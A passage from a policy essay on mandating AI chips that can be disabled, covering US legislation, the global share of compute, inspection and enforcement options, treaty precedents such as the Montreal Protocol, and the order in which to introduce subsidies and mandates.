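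The November elections and the scandal around Nvidia's chief executive improved the bills' chances. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, promised to work to keep them in the final version, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December the last committee chairman the sponsors needed agreed to include them. Eastland reports that the bills had changed very little. By 4 December negotiators had not published the final text and neither chamber had voted on it, so the wording on kill switches could still change.

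Foster's next proposal would come much closer to chips that can be disabled. He told MIT Technology Review that in the new year he intends to introduce a bill requiring licences to operate advanced GPUs, with the licence checked before a chip could connect. Depending on the details, an owner without a licence might be unable to use its chips, as in Petrie's design. Foster has not published the bill's text, and the unanimous committee vote for tracking is weak evidence of how his colleagues would vote on a power to stop chips.

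### Is one country enough?

The June draft does not apply to chips in the United States. Gomes, citing Epoch AI data, puts about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance in the United States and about 15% in China, which leaves about 10% elsewhere. A rule on disableable chips with the same scope as the Chip Security Act would miss most of the world's compute.

| Rule | Largest cut a pause could make |
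|---|---|
| American rule for exported chips only | About 10% |
| American rule for exported and domestic chips | About 85% |
| American and Chinese rules | Close to 100%, before exemptions |

The table assumes that China's chips are outside American rules and, generously, that owners have replaced every chip the rule covers. Even so, the United States alone could not reach the 90% cut that Vitalik Buterin wants. The June draft of the act would also let Commerce waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and foreign chips without the controls were available in sufficient volume. Commerce would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis. If a rule requiring disableable chips had a similar waiver, a rival maker such as Huawei could lead Commerce to waive it by producing enough chips without the controls.

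Gomes argues for an international body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. A chip inspectorate could count accelerators and test whether samples stop without a valid signature. It should be separate from the signers, so that one organisation doesn't both order a pause and judge who has broken it. The nuclear agency cannot punish anyone itself, but its board can report a country to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block action.

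Governments would therefore have to enforce the rule, most plausibly through the supply of chipmaking equipment. Chip factories depend on equipment from a few countries, which could refuse to sell to any factory that made uncontrolled accelerators. Congress is already considering similar pressure for a different purpose. Under the Match Act, one of the other two bills in the defence package, American officials would first negotiate with allies over selling chipmaking tools to China and then impose controls on foreign companies. These controls would cost the allies sales, since the Dutch toolmaker ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. Supply pressure would work less well on China, which is building its own industry to escape it, so its government would have to agree to the rule.

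The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the most encouraging precedent. It restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and from the early 1990s richer members paid poorer ones to comply. Every country eventually joined. But manufacturers had substitutes to sell, and no army depended on the chemicals. Chips that can be disabled would give a country's generals a military reason to stay out.

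### The order that works best

| Measure | Who pays | Precedent | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy | Taxpayers, about $39 billion a year at a 1% chance of a pause | Electronic health records | Buyers also keep uncontrolled chips |
| Compensation fund | Taxpayers, after a pause | Germany's reactors | Buyers doubt that the money will come |
| Government orders | Existing budgets | Clipper | Nobody else buys |
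| Easier exports | Almost nobody | Encryption exports, H200 | Either government changes its mind |
| National mandate | Owners and their customers | Telephone tapping law | Gaps in coverage |
| International mandate | Owners, with help from richer countries | Montreal Protocol | A rival power refuses |

Governments should place orders for the chips early, because a mandate for an untested chip would fail at the first serious lapse. The compensation law should also come before any mandate. Once buyers have no choice, a government has less reason to offer them generous terms, and buyers who know this will lobby harder against the mandate.

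A national mandate should then follow quickly, and it should cover chips installed domestically. At Nvidia's 2026 rate, each year of delay adds 23 million H100-equivalents of uncontrolled compute. For a shutdown to still cut total compute by 90%, those chips would have to be offset by 207 million H100-equivalents that can be disabled, about two years of Nvidia's output at the rate expected in 2028. A mandate that covered every seller would also let cloud companies pass the cost on to customers. If only one operator raised its rents by 7%, it would lose customers to competitors, but it would lose far fewer if they all had to do the same.

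Announcing the mandate long in advance would encourage stockpiling, but new silicon takes at least 18 months to design. A firmware version could be used in the meantime if it proved reliable. Subsidies are most useful at this stage for retiring old chips, which a rule on new sales would not cover. Easier exports could persuade the Gulf and Southeast Asia to accept the chips while Washington negotiated with Beijing.

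Some countries will want to wait until others have joined, and a treaty can allow this by taking effect only when enough of them ratify it. The threshold has to be realistic. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by 44 named countries and has never come into force. The Montreal Protocol needed 11 countries that accounted for two-thirds of consumption of the chemicals it controls, and took effect in 15 months. A treaty on chips that stop without outside approval could not rely on a share of compute alone, because the United States could pass two-thirds by itself. It would also have to require China's ratification, which would let China keep it from taking effect.
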